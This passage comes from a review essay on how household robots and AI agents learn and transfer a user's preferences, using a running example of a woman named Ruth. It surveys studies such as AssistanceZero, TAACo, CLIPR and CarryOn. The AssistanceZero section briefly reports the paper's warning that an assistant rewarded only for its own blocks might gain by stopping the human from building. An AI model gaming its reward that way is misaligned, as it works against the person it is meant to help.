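The researchers first used a single task, reaching past a wall, with 60,000 runs by a simulated expert. The arm learned to move at the right speed. But when they used the learned reward to train a new controller from scratch on the same task, the new controller didn't learn the right speed. The correlation between the learned reward and the true one was only 0.18.

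This is probably because the discriminator kept changing to correct the arm's current mistakes. By the end of training, it only had to correct an arm that already moved almost like the expert, so its scores for an untrained arm's clumsy movements could be wrong.

Next, the researchers varied the target within one task, for instance by putting the drawer in five different places. A new controller trained on the resulting reward reached 82–93% of the target speed when the drawer was somewhere new, but only 20–50% on a different task. An arm with no common-sense reward reached about 40% on the task used in the final experiment, so the learned reward seems to have helped little or not at all outside its own task.

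In the final experiment, the learner saw experts perform six tasks, with five targets each. The researchers then used the learned reward to train a new controller on a seventh task.

| Reward used on the new task | Gripper speed (target 0.8) | Size of commands (target 3) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 | 100% |
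| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 2.75 | 99–100% |
| Whole reward learned, without the split | 0.11 | 1.30 | 64–68% |

The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap in speed and 86% of the gap in command size. On the new task, its correlation with the true speed reward was 0.88.

This is a real test of carry-over, and the result is good. But it depends heavily on knowing the task reward. The learner in the last row, which had to work without it, did worst even though it had seen expert runs of the test task. A household agent usually has to guess the task reward. When Ruth clears the table, for example, the agent may not know whether she is expecting guests.

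The experiment was easier than a home in two other ways. One number, the same in every task, described how the arm should carry out a task, whereas Ruth's attitude to price varies. The learner also had 10,000 demonstrations of each task, which would take Ruth 27 years to provide at one breakfast a day.

### What the state of a home reveals

A household agent may be able to learn something about Ruth's preferences without any demonstrations, because she has already arranged her flat to suit herself. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a way to use this evidence. People who give a robot a task tend to forget to mention what should stay the same. For example, a robot waiter rewarded only for serving dishes quickly has no reason to keep dirt off the furniture. Penalizing every change the robot makes would be too crude, because a robot asked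 for a cup of coffee might then buy one to avoid using the coffee machine.

In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now. Since it is intact, the robot can infer that she wants it that way. The robot can also infer goals to pursue. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked, because someone put them in the basket.

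The algorithm assumes that a person acted in the room for some time before the robot arrived, and that she usually chose good actions. For each possible θ, the probability of the state s₀ in which the robot finds the room is the sum over every past that could have produced it:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), over all pasts that end in s₀

The robot then looks for the θ that makes this probability as high as possible.

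Suppose a vase stands in Ruth's narrow hall. If she doesn't care about it, she has a 1% chance of knocking it over each day, and if she does care, the chance is 0.01%. After a year, the vase has a 96% chance of still standing if she cares, but only a 2.6% chance if she doesn't. A robot that started out undecided and finds the vase still standing should be 97% sure that she cares.

If the vase stands on a high shelf that Ruth goes near once a year, the same calculation raises the robot's estimate only from 50% to 50.2%. Shah and Krasheninnikov found this limitation in one of their test rooms, where the vase was far from Alice's usual routes. The robot also learns little from dust on the vase, because dust collects whether or not Ruth minds it.

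Their robot acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the one its owner specified. The two can conflict. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to clean it, even though she has just asked it to. Shah and Krasheninnikov would ideally like the robot to notice the conflict and ask her, but in their experiments it just adds the rewards.

For Ruth's agent, this would be a useful starting point for every chore. It requires no effort from her and works on the first day. It also improves on the rule "leave it where it is" because it gives the agent an idea of which things matter most to her. But some of her preferences, such as quiet before seven, leave no trace in the flat.

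The agent also can't tell from one look whether it is seeing a lasting preference or a task in progress, like a half-finished jigsaw on the table. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggested splitting the inferred reward into a task part and a "frame" part, which covers what should stay unchanged. The agent could learn the frame from many people, or from one person whose tasks change. A similar split later worked in the robot-arm experiment, though that experiment used demonstrations and a known task reward.

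The tests used small grid worlds where the robot knew the effect of every action. They show only a weak form of carry-over, from whatever Alice had been doing to the robot's own errand in the same room. In a home, the evidence would also get worse with time, because after a few months of tidying, the state of the flat would reflect the agent's choices as well as Ruth's. The agent should therefore keep a record of how it first found things.

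### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

In the experiments so far, the agent first learned a reward and then acted on it. In an assistance game, the agent has to help while still learning what the person wants. *AssistanceZero* trains an assistant to do this in a block-building game based on Minecraft.

The human player sees the blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. They build together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each incorrect one. The blueprints are based on a collection of 2,586 houses built by people, which Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019) released with *CraftAssist*, a framework for studying game assistants. The researchers kept some houses out of training and used them for testing.

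A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this game. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. With careful tuning, which included rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, it built about 7% of the house. The paper warns that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

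AssistanceZero does better by separating prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. In chess, the rules determine the result of every move. In the building game, the assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor which blocks are correct. Its neural network therefore estimates four things:

- which block the blueprint has in each cell,
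- what the human will do next,
- which of its own actions look promising,
- how many points the pair can expect from here on.

The assistant then simulates many possible futures. In each one, it tries an action, simulates a likely human response, and scores the result using its current guess about the blueprint. If it is 80% sure that an empty cell should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If it is 40% sure, the expected value is −0.2, so it is better to wait and watch.

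With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house. The pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the human alone, and the human took 158 actions instead of 200. Switching off the look-ahead after training made no difference, so it seems to help mostly by improving training.

The simulated human also has to be realistic. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several ways of modelling them. Models that maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. A model that imitated people predicted them well, but its small errors added up. It finished only 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while real players finished 95%. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 91%. A household agent trained with a perfectly efficient simulated Ruth would probably misinterpret what the real Ruth does.

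The researchers used this combined model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained much like language models. One learned to predict human actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing code. The other had the same training, followed by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate an experienced player acting as an assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant |
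|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| *AssistanceZero* | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

This is a large difference, but the imitator learned from only nine sessions with an expert assistant, so it might do better with more data. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs. They point out that a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to rate.

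They then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the human expert scored 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the fine-tuned assistant 1.7. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed other wrong blocks by itself.

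That is generalization within one house, and the assistant carries nothing it learns about the player over to the next house. It learns in training what houses tend to look like, which helps with any player. But if one player always wanted wooden floors, the assistant would have to learn that again in every house. To test carry-over, the game would need players with lasting tastes who build several houses, and preferably gardens and bridges too.

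*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, another recent study of assistance games, by Li, Shi and colleagues, examines how a person teaches a robot. A person can teach well only if she has some idea of what the robot already believes, and earlier models assumed that she knows this exactly. In this study, the simulated person estimates the robot's beliefs from its actions. She keeps many guesses and drops those that fit its behaviour badly. This led to better alignment than three existing methods in two simulated scenarios. The person's preferences are fixed throughout, and the study does not test whether what the robot learns carries over to another task.

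### Goals that emerge in conversation

Unlike the player's blueprint, a shopping list may change during the task. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and mentions only after a question that it must contain no dairy. Because no designer could list every such goal in advance, θ in the paper's "open-universe assistance games" is a set of goals written in ordinary language that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation.

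The GOOD method uses a language model for each step. After every exchange, the model proposes sets of goals that the person might have, including some she hasn't stated, and removes sets that no longer seem likely. To rank the rest, it compares them two at a time and judges which fits the conversation better. Each comparison adds two win points to the winner and two loss points to the loser. A set's score is the share of its points that come from wins, so a set with four wins and one loss has 8 out of 10, or 0.8. The agent acts on sets with high scores and enough comparisons, and it can ask the person about the others.

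Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was among 20 candidates, comparing candidates in pairs found it every time, while asking the model for the most likely candidate found it about 60% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, every method got only 27–37% right, because ranking can't find a correct answer that isn't among the candidates.

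The full tests covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. The comparison agents worked from the whole conversation or a summary, without a list of goals. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed these agents, at a slightly higher cost. The advantage was smaller in shopping, where many baskets would have been acceptable.

The evidence for better assistance is fairly weak. Language models both played the users and scored the results, although their scores agreed well with human raters' scores in a small check. GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, but partly because the test penalized agents that showed no goals.

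The method also has two problems with standing prohibitions. First, the formal reward is the number of goals satisfied, so an agent that satisfies four of Ruth's minor wishes but buys her muesli with nuts still scores four out of five. Second, the agent removes goals once it has satisfied them, which makes sense for "buy flour", but "no nuts" must stay in force after she has paid.

GOOD only follows the current conversation, so these experiments don't test carry-over either. Still, its format would suit a lasting user model, because Ruth could read the list at the end of a shopping trip and mark which entries should apply next time.

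### What the agent treats as similar

The agent has to decide which new situations Ruth's preferences apply to, whether it stores them as numbers or as sentences. Suppose she gives own-brand washing-up liquid 90 points out of 100 and own-brand cat treats 10. To predict her rating of own-brand cat food, the agent could take a weighted average of the two scores. It predicts 74 if it gives the washing-up liquid a weight of 0.8 because that and the cat food are both cheap, but 26 if it gives the treats that weight because they and the cat food are both for the cat.

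Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied whether agents learn values better if they judge similarity as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were. The researchers also collected similarity judgements from various language models and gave each model's judgements to a simple learning agent.

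Each agent learned from feedback on 25 of the actions over 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's made better choices in both phases and took fewer immoral actions while learning. Mistakes about how new actions resemble familiar ones harmed the agents' choices more than mistakes about the familiar ones alone, as the researchers' mathematical analysis had predicted.

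An agent can apply what it has learned too widely. In an earlier simulation with made-up scores, an agent whose similarity judgements were too far from the truth did worse than a standard method that used no similarity judgements. Such an agent would do better to learn about each product separately.

The researchers repeated the experiment with ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness. Human-like similarity helped with nearly all of them. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where similarity had no statistically significant effect on choices among new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on the individual.

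That exception matters for a household agent, because many of Ruth's preferences are individual too. The experiment's scores were averages over 20 people, so the study shows that agents can learn widely shared judgements this way, but not whether they can learn one person's taste. It also tests generalization only to new actions within one kind of judgement, so it doesn't show that an agent can use what it learned in one chore to do another.

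### What counts as waste, and how much Ruth minds it

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, which first learns what serves a value, which people share, and then how much weight a particular person gives that value, which differs between people. The agent could learn the shared part from many households, which might agree, for example, that letting fruit rot and buying too much bread are both wasteful. It would then only have to learn how much Ruth minds waste, and could start at breakfast.

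The paper's example is a choice between two routes. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For someone who cares twice as much about time as fuel, the city route is worth 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the highway because the fuel it saves outweighs the extra time. An agent that knew only that she ranks time above fuel would wrongly choose the city route.

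The method learns what serves a value from pairs of behaviours, each rated by how much better one serves the value than the other. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from a person's behaviour how much weight she gives each value. In a simulation of firefighters who weigh professional practice against saving people whatever the consequences, it recovered the weights almost exactly. More than 99% of the time, the learned model also correctly predicted which of two courses of action a firefighter would prefer.

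The results were less clear-cut in a simulation based on Shanghai's road network, where drivers cared about fuel, comfort and time in different proportions. One driver gave fuel no weight, comfort 0.33 and time 0.67, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. This happened because fast roads in the simulation also tended to use less fuel, so a driver who cared only about time and comfort looked much like one who cared a little about fuel. The learned weights still led to essentially the same routes as the true weights.

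The error would matter in a city where fast roads use more fuel. Suppose two routes are equally comfortable, but one saves 0.6 units of time and uses 2 more units of fuel. The driver would take it, because the time saved is worth 0.40 to her and she doesn't mind the extra fuel. An agent with the learned weights would value the time saved at 0.27 and the extra fuel at 0.30, so it would choose the other route.

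Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues didn't test their weights in a second environment, so they don't show whether the weights carry over. They also made the inference easier by using the simulated people's complete policies, whereas a real agent would see only a limited number of their choices. They assume everyone agrees on what serves each value. If Ruth thinks it is wasteful to throw out a half-full jar and most people don't, the shared part of the model will be wrong for her.

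They suggest that future work let the weights depend on context, a fix that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discussed. A driver might usually care most about time, but care most about sustainability in densely populated areas. An agent would then need examples from both contexts to learn where one ends and the other begins.

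## Trials with robots and people

Simulated people usually keep the preferences researchers gave them from one task to the next, but real people's preferences may change. The most direct tests of whether real preferences carry over use assembly tasks, where a model predicts how someone will do a long job from how they did a short one.

### From a short job to a long one

Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, had 19 graduate students assemble two models. The short task had six steps, such as screwing in a long bolt or threading a wire through spacers, and took about four minutes. The long one, a model airplane, had 17 steps and took about nine minutes. Participants chose the order of steps in both tasks, and the researchers didn't tell them that one task would be used to predict the other.

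To compare the tasks, the researchers described each step using features that apply to both: whether the participant keeps the same part in hand, whether they keep the same tool, and how much physical and mental effort the step takes early or late in the job. Participants rated the effort themselves. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to find the feature weights that best explained the order of a participant's steps in the short task. They then used the same weights to predict each next step in building the airplane.

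The predictions were right 87% of the time. Picking any permitted step at random was right 54% of the time, partly because few steps remain towards the end, and using random weights on the same six features was right 83% of the time. So most of the accuracy came from the features and the airplane's own constraints, and learning each person's weights added only about four percentage points. Those weights mattered most at the start, when three steps were possible. The model predicted the first step correctly for 11 of the 19 participants, while guessing would have been right for about six.

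One participant stayed with the same part whenever possible and left tiring steps for last in both tasks. The model got 15 of that participant's 17 steps right. It got the other two wrong because the last steps of the short task were also mentally harder, so it wrongly learned a preference for postponing mental effort too. Another participant left the propeller hub until the end, apparently for fear of breaking the propellers, and the model had no feature for that concern.

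In a second study, *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2023), 18 students built the same airplane while a robot arm fetched the parts it predicted they would need next. The arm started with the weights it had learned in the short task and revised them whenever a prediction was wrong. The researchers later used recordings of the sessions to work out how much the starting weights and the revisions each contributed.

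| Starting weights | Revised during the job | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in the short task | Yes | 81.8% |
| Random | Yes | 79.2% |
| Learned in the short task | No | 76.9% |

Carry-over added 2.6 points and revision added 4.9. Both differences were statistically significant, the first only barely. A robot that started with no knowledge of the person but kept learning did slightly better than one that relied entirely on what it had learned in the short task. In simulations where people's preferences reversed between the two tasks, revision brought the robot back to about the level of a random start. This suggests that Ruth's agent should start a new chore with its existing beliefs about her, as long as it gives them up easily.

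The practical gain was small. Participants spent about 174 seconds waiting for the robot when it anticipated which parts they needed, compared with 184 when it fetched parts only on request, and the total time didn't differ significantly. Still, 14 of the 18 preferred the robot that anticipated their needs. Its errors were easy to correct, because the arm asked for confirmation before delivering a part and only had to go back for another one. A mistake such as ordering the wrong cat food is harder to correct once the agent has placed the order.

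Nemlekar and colleagues also tested a remedy for missing features. They removed "keeps the same part" from the model and recruited ten more people. When someone performed a step much earlier or later than predicted, the robot showed a list of possible reasons and asked which one applied. Accuracy rose from 71% to 84%. But the designers had written the list, so the robot could only learn about reasons they had already thought of.

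Their simulations also showed that adding features without such evidence made predictions worse. Milli and colleagues had found that superfluous features did no lasting harm, but their robot had far longer to learn that a feature didn't matter, while the simulated job here had only ten steps. It may therefore be better to give a household agent many features for breakfast, which it makes every day, and fewer for a chore it does twice a year.

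### Which task to watch

In both studies the researchers designed the short task by hand. In *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to choose it automatically. The robot needs only weights that lead to the right actions in the next task, not people's exact weights, so the task that reveals most about those weights isn't necessarily the best choice.

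Suppose there are four equally common kinds of person, A, B, C and D, and only D shops differently from the rest. A robot that watches someone at breakfast can tell A and B from C and D, while a robot that watches them tidy can tell only whether they are D. Breakfast gives more information overall, 1 bit compared with 0.81, because it splits people evenly. But tidying predicts the shopping perfectly, whereas breakfast leaves the robot unable to tell C from D.

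The researchers' second measure accounts for this. For each person, it calculates the share of everyone who behaves like her in the first task who also behave like her in the second. After breakfast, the share is 1 for A and B, who shop alike, and 0.5 for C and D, so the average is 0.75. Tidying scores 1. In simulations, this measure predicted accuracy better than the amount of information did, and it sometimes selected a two-step task over a four-step one.

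Nineteen students then performed two short tasks and the airplane assembly. Predictions from the higher-scoring task were right 81% of the time, and those from the lower-scoring task 75%. In the lower-scoring task, any two steps that shared a tool also shared a part, so the robot couldn't learn whether a person cared about keeping the tool or the part. Ruth's nut-free muesli in its blue box posed the same problem, and the remedy is a chore in which the two features don't always occur together.

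The figures were much lower in an online assembly game with 22 players, at 42% for the most informative short task and 36% for one that revealed nothing about preferences because everyone had to follow the same order. Many players performed poorly or changed their preferences between tasks. The students in the laboratory had practised each task and planned their order in advance, which probably made them more consistent than most people are in everyday chores.

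Stefanos Nikolaidis, a co-author of all three studies, said in USC Viterbi's *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds* (2023) that he expected similar findings for preparing meals, rearranging furniture and house repairs. The team had tested only assembly by then, and the 2024 study was also limited to assembly. The features may also be harder to find at home, because effort and tool changes describe every step of an assembly but don't explain why Ruth eats the older fruit first.

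### From one household task to another

Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, come closest to testing whether preferences carry over from one chore to another. They interviewed five people aged 65 to 85 about 74 to 85 household tasks each, such as watering plants, folding laundry and pouring oil into a pan. For each task, participants said whether a robot should do it now, do it later, remind them to do it, or leave it alone, and they could add reasons and exceptions.

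The TAACo system describes a task by concepts such as the fragility of the objects or the dullness of the work. GPT-4 rates how well each concept fits, and a small model learns from the person's answers which concepts matter to her. If she won't let the robot cook pasta because she is particular about food, the system can infer that she would also rather cook her own omelette, but that the robot may clear the counter afterwards.

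After feedback on 40 tasks, TAACo chose the right response for 71% of the tasks it hadn't seen. With the same feedback, GPT-4 was right on about 61% and a set of if-then rules on 46%. The rules rarely matched a new task, and most of their correct answers came from the default of doing the job at once. Without the concepts, TAACo's accuracy fell to 58.5%.

When the researchers corrected GPT-4's ratings using the participants' own explanations, accuracy rose to 89%, so most of the errors came from misdescribing the task rather than misunderstanding the person. For example, GPT-4 had rated a pot as involving an open flame. It also had no information about how each participant saw the tasks. One thought of mixing cake batter as cooking, which she was particular about, while another was happy to trust a robot with a recipe.

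About 9% of the time, TAACo would have done something the person wanted it to leave to her. Some of these prohibitions can't be inferred from answers about other chores, such as cooking and laundry. One participant didn't want the robot to touch a pet, but the training examples included neither of the two pet-grooming tasks, so a robot would have to ask before first touching the animal.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from five people answering questions about imagined situations, and the researchers used a real robot only for a demonstration. They also split the data by individual task, so the model could learn from one cooking task and be tested on another. That is easier than using what it learned from Ruth's breakfasts to predict her preferences for her first shopping trip. TAACo also predicts who should do a task and when, but not how, so it might learn that Ruth wants the shopping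 done for her but not what to buy.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), a newer system, learns a similar preference without interviews. The robot watches which tasks a person does herself and which she hands over. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, including strength, reaching overhead, bending and memory. A simple classifier then learns which demands make her ask for help. Because different chores can involve the same demands, such as bending, what the robot learns in one room can apply in another.

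When a request is vague, the system proposes several ways to help. It scores each for relevance to what the person has been doing, then multiplies that score by the estimated chance that the person would want help with it. Suppose Ruth says "help me with the laundry". Pressing the washer's buttons might score 0.9 for relevance but only 0.2 for preference, because she always presses them herself, so the combined score is 0.18. Picking a sock up off the floor might score 0.7 and 0.8, for a combined score of 0.56, so the robot offers to pick up the sock.

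Aliasghari and Nejat tested three home scenarios, each with ten runs. The person in the videos had asked for help only with tasks that required reaching high in the first scenario, bending in the second, and heavy lifting in the third. In each scenario, she then made the same vague request about the laundry. At least one of the robot's top two suggestions both fitted her pattern and helped with the washing in 9 of the reaching runs and in all of the bending and lifting runs. Without the preference model, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in 7 of the reaching runs and 6 of the lifting runs. The bending scenario is weaker evidence because a sock in plain view on the floor prompted suggestions even without the model.

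The system applied patterns from earlier activities to a new request, but those patterns were far cleaner than those of a real household, where a person may ask the robot to fetch a high box because she can't reach it, because her hands are full, or because the robot happens to be standing there. The system took about a minute to produce its suggestions, or 20 to 24 seconds with less computation and somewhat worse results. The researchers also tried it on a physical robot at a university reception desk, where a team member played the receptionist. They have not yet run a user study.

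PARAssist trains only on the past seven days. If Ruth hurts her back, the robot soon learns to do the bending, and after she recovers, it stops assuming that she needs help. But a week is too short to learn about chores she does once a month.

### Rules in ordinary language

Several household robots store preferences as sentences. TidyBot (Wu et al., 2023) uses a language model to summarize a few examples of where someone puts things into general rules, which the robot then applies to objects it hasn't seen. If Ruth's mugs and glasses go on the open shelf, her bowls may well belong there too.

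Such a rule would also help a robot unload the dishwasher, because it specifies where clean things go. It would be less useful for loading the dishwasher, where the arrangement depends on water jets and space, and the robot couldn't use it to work out which mug Ruth wants for her coffee. The rule records a destination but not her reason for choosing it. If she keeps the mugs on the open shelf because she can't reach the cupboard, that reason also applies to the muesli when the robot puts the shopping away, whereas liking to look at the mugs wouldn't.

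Some preferences that suit one chore are harmful in another. The benchmark in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) covers tidying, cleaning, packing and loading, and gives a typical preference for each. The default for tidying a table is to lay everything flat instead of stacking it. For unloading a car, it is to put things in the same container. A robot that applied the table preference to the car would lay the shopping out on the drive instead of putting it in a container. Participants rate a picture of the finished job from 0 to 10, and this simple measure could also expose this kind of error.

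In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) compared TidyBot's approach with CLIPR, a system that asks the person questions before it writes the rules. Language models simulated the users in three sets of household choices.

| Choices | No knowledge of the user | TidyBot | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 50.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
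| Where to put objects | 28.0% | 35.5% | 47.8% |
| Which drink, fruit or other item to fetch | 30.8% | 31.0% | 67.1% |

In the last row, each user had a strict order of preference within ten categories, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. TidyBot apparently couldn't work out those orders from eleven examples, while CLIPR could ask about them. Even after asking a few questions, CLIPR got fewer than half of the placements right.

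In a study of CLIPR, 30 people aged 18 to 30 each answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences, and the system then chose among written options in 55 situations. In 14 familiar situations, CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a method that keeps the conversation and rereads it for every decision. The other 41 changed who was present, the time of day or the objects, and some were set outside the kitchen but tested the same underlying preference. In those, CLIPR scored 87.3% and the other method 85.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

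Preferences that people stated about the kitchen helped with choices outside it, at least on paper. It is hard to say how much they helped, because the study had no comparison with a system that knew nothing about the person, and common sense may have been enough for many of the unfamiliar situations. For choices outside the kitchen, turning the conversation into rules had no clear advantage over keeping the conversation itself.

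Over-application can start when a system writes a rule. In one example from the study, CLIPR asked whether the person liked a drink with a meal to be cold or hot, and the person always answered cold. CLIPR then wrote a rule to serve all drinks cold. The same person said to avoid caffeine after two in the afternoon, but CLIPR's rule was to avoid it after lunch. Nearly all participants agreed that their rules represented them accurately, but a person who reads "always serve drinks cold" may not realize that the rule includes her morning coffee until the robot serves it cold.

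CLIPR also guards against bad feedback by accepting a change to its rules only if the new rules explain its recent decisions at least as well as the old ones. When the researchers had a simulated user give misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes. But it would also resist a real change in Ruth's preferences, because her new tastes would fit her old choices badly. Hyk and Saisubramanian say they assume that preferences stay stable and that revisions correct errors in what the system first learned.

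*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) addresses how to make a robot act on a preference once it knows it. Its method learns to recognize a preference from labelled demonstrations of some tasks, labels demonstrations of new tasks, and trains the robot on those. In simulation, it recognized the preference in new tasks 96.4% of the time, and the robot followed the requested preference 24.4 percentage points more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. The method also worked across types of task on a real robot. It mostly handles two-way choices from a preset list, and someone must still tell the robot which option Ruth prefers.

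### Keeping a preference and changing it

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a memory of this kind with a robot arm. It leaves the model that controls the arm unchanged and builds a planner around it. The planner reads two stores, one with information about users and one with the locations of things in the home. During a conversation it saves lasting preferences but not temporary instructions, and afterwards a second process rereads the conversation for anything it missed. This distinction between lasting and temporary is a verbal version of the split between θ and Rₜ, and it relies on a language model's judgement of which is which.

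In the main test, the arm made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. The researchers mentioned a dietary preference to it among unrelated remarks, restarted the program, and then said only "Make me a sandwich". All 24 subtasks it chose were correct, the same as when the request spelled out the recipe. After they revised the preference in another conversation, 20 of 24 were correct.

The drop may matter more than the perfect score, because when a preference changes, the robot has to stop using the old one. The measure also weights all mistakes equally, so forgetting a lettuce leaf counts the same as serving ham to a new vegetarian. If Ruth developed a second allergy, she would want to know whether any of the four mistakes involved serving a food the person had stopped eating.

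A second test involved packing for a run, the gym, the park or work. The robot chose among a cap, a cup, an umbrella, a charger and a towel, using the person's habits, the planned activity and the weather where she lived. It got all 16 subtasks right with her habits in memory and 16 of 20 right without them. Common sense was usually enough, as when packing an umbrella for rain, but the robot needed her habits for the exceptions.

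Memory of the home helped the planner find objects faster. In simulation, it had to choose which of four places to search for an object, and the median time to find it fell from 28.6 seconds without memory to 7.0 with it. The planner also chose the right place in all 88 trials with memory, compared with 77 without. After the researchers moved the objects, it both added the new location to its memory and deleted the old one in 76 of 88 trials.

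In a demonstration, a robot used both its record of a user's vegetarian diet and its notes on where food was. The user asked for lunch, and the notes listed a carrot under a pink lid. The robot lifted the lid, found meat, corrected the note and declined to serve the meat. A robot that had memorized "serve what is under the pink lid" would have served it.

The arm also needed recovery routines for the physical work. When someone took an object from its gripper and put it elsewhere, the original control model finished the task in 3 of 20 attempts. A recovery routine raised this to 9, and a version the system had revised after earlier failures raised it to 18. Without such routines, Ruth would often be unable to tell whether the robot had misunderstood her or dropped the carrot.

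Wang and colleagues do not report recruiting participants, and their scores count subtasks rather than measure people's satisfaction. The experiments also tested whether the robot retained preferences much more than whether it applied them to other chores. The robot used a learned food preference for food and learned packing habits for packing. Because the planner reads the whole profile for every request, a preference from one chore can affect another, but nothing tests whether it should.

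### Questions about one's own cup

Someone still has to supply the knowledge, and people are often poor judges of what a robot needs to know. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave people smart glasses that share their view with a household robot, so that the system could question them as they went about their day. When the wearer picks up a cup, the system lists chores in which the robot might later handle it, such as serving a drink, washing up or putting things away. For each chore, it looks for a personal fact that could change what the robot does.

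The system then rates each missing fact from 0 to 2 for its connection to what the person is doing and from 0 to 2 for its future usefulness, and multiplies the two ratings. While Ruth drinks from a cup, what she usually drinks from it might score 2 × 2 = 4 and where the cup belongs might score 1 × 2 = 2, so the system asks about the drink. This is close to the earlier argument that a question is worth more to an agent with many chores, except that a fact with no connection to the present activity scores zero however useful it would be.

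Eighteen people, most of them undergraduates, put away household objects in a laboratory furnished as a home. They did three rounds of five objects each. In one round they decided for themselves what to tell a robot, in another the robot asked them questions after they had finished tidying, and in the third it asked while they tidied. They rated the burden of each round from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

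| | Person decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall what one did with the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Participants who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 11 |

When the robot asked questions, participants had to do much less guessing about what to teach it, but their overall workload did not change significantly. Some did not realize that the use of a laptop or a cup was worth mentioning until the robot asked. Because the robot asked during the chore, they also did not have to recall later where they had put things and why. Asking during the chore seemed to interrupt them more, though the evidence is weak, and some questions came after the person had moved on to another object.

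One participant wanted the robot to do more than say it had remembered, and complained, "I don't know what you remembered." Knowing what it remembered matters more when the robot will use the answer in several chores. If Ruth says she uses a cup only for water, the system should keep the word "only", and a spoken summary would let her check that it has. Another participant wanted the system to process such information locally and not upload it to a company.

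Hu and colleagues measured how people felt about teaching the robot, not whether it learned the right facts or served anyone better later. The robot could look up a cup by its owner and use, but the study did not include this. A single session also can't show whether people would still answer the robot's questions in the third month.

### Several people in one home

Unlike Ruth, many robot owners live with other people. The five people in Patel and Chernova's study agreed only slightly about what a robot should do, averaging 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People who share a home may have more similar preferences, but if they differed this much, an agent that averaged their preferences would probably suit none of them very well.

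A robot that helps several people must first be able to keep their preferences separate. Wang and colleagues tested this in the packing task by giving the robot profiles of two users with different homes and habits, then having one of them ask for help. The robot got 16 of 18 subtasks right, compared with 16 of 16 when it knew only one user. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance, and the errors may not have come from using the wrong person's habits. Still, a household would want higher accuracy where medicines or allergies are involved.

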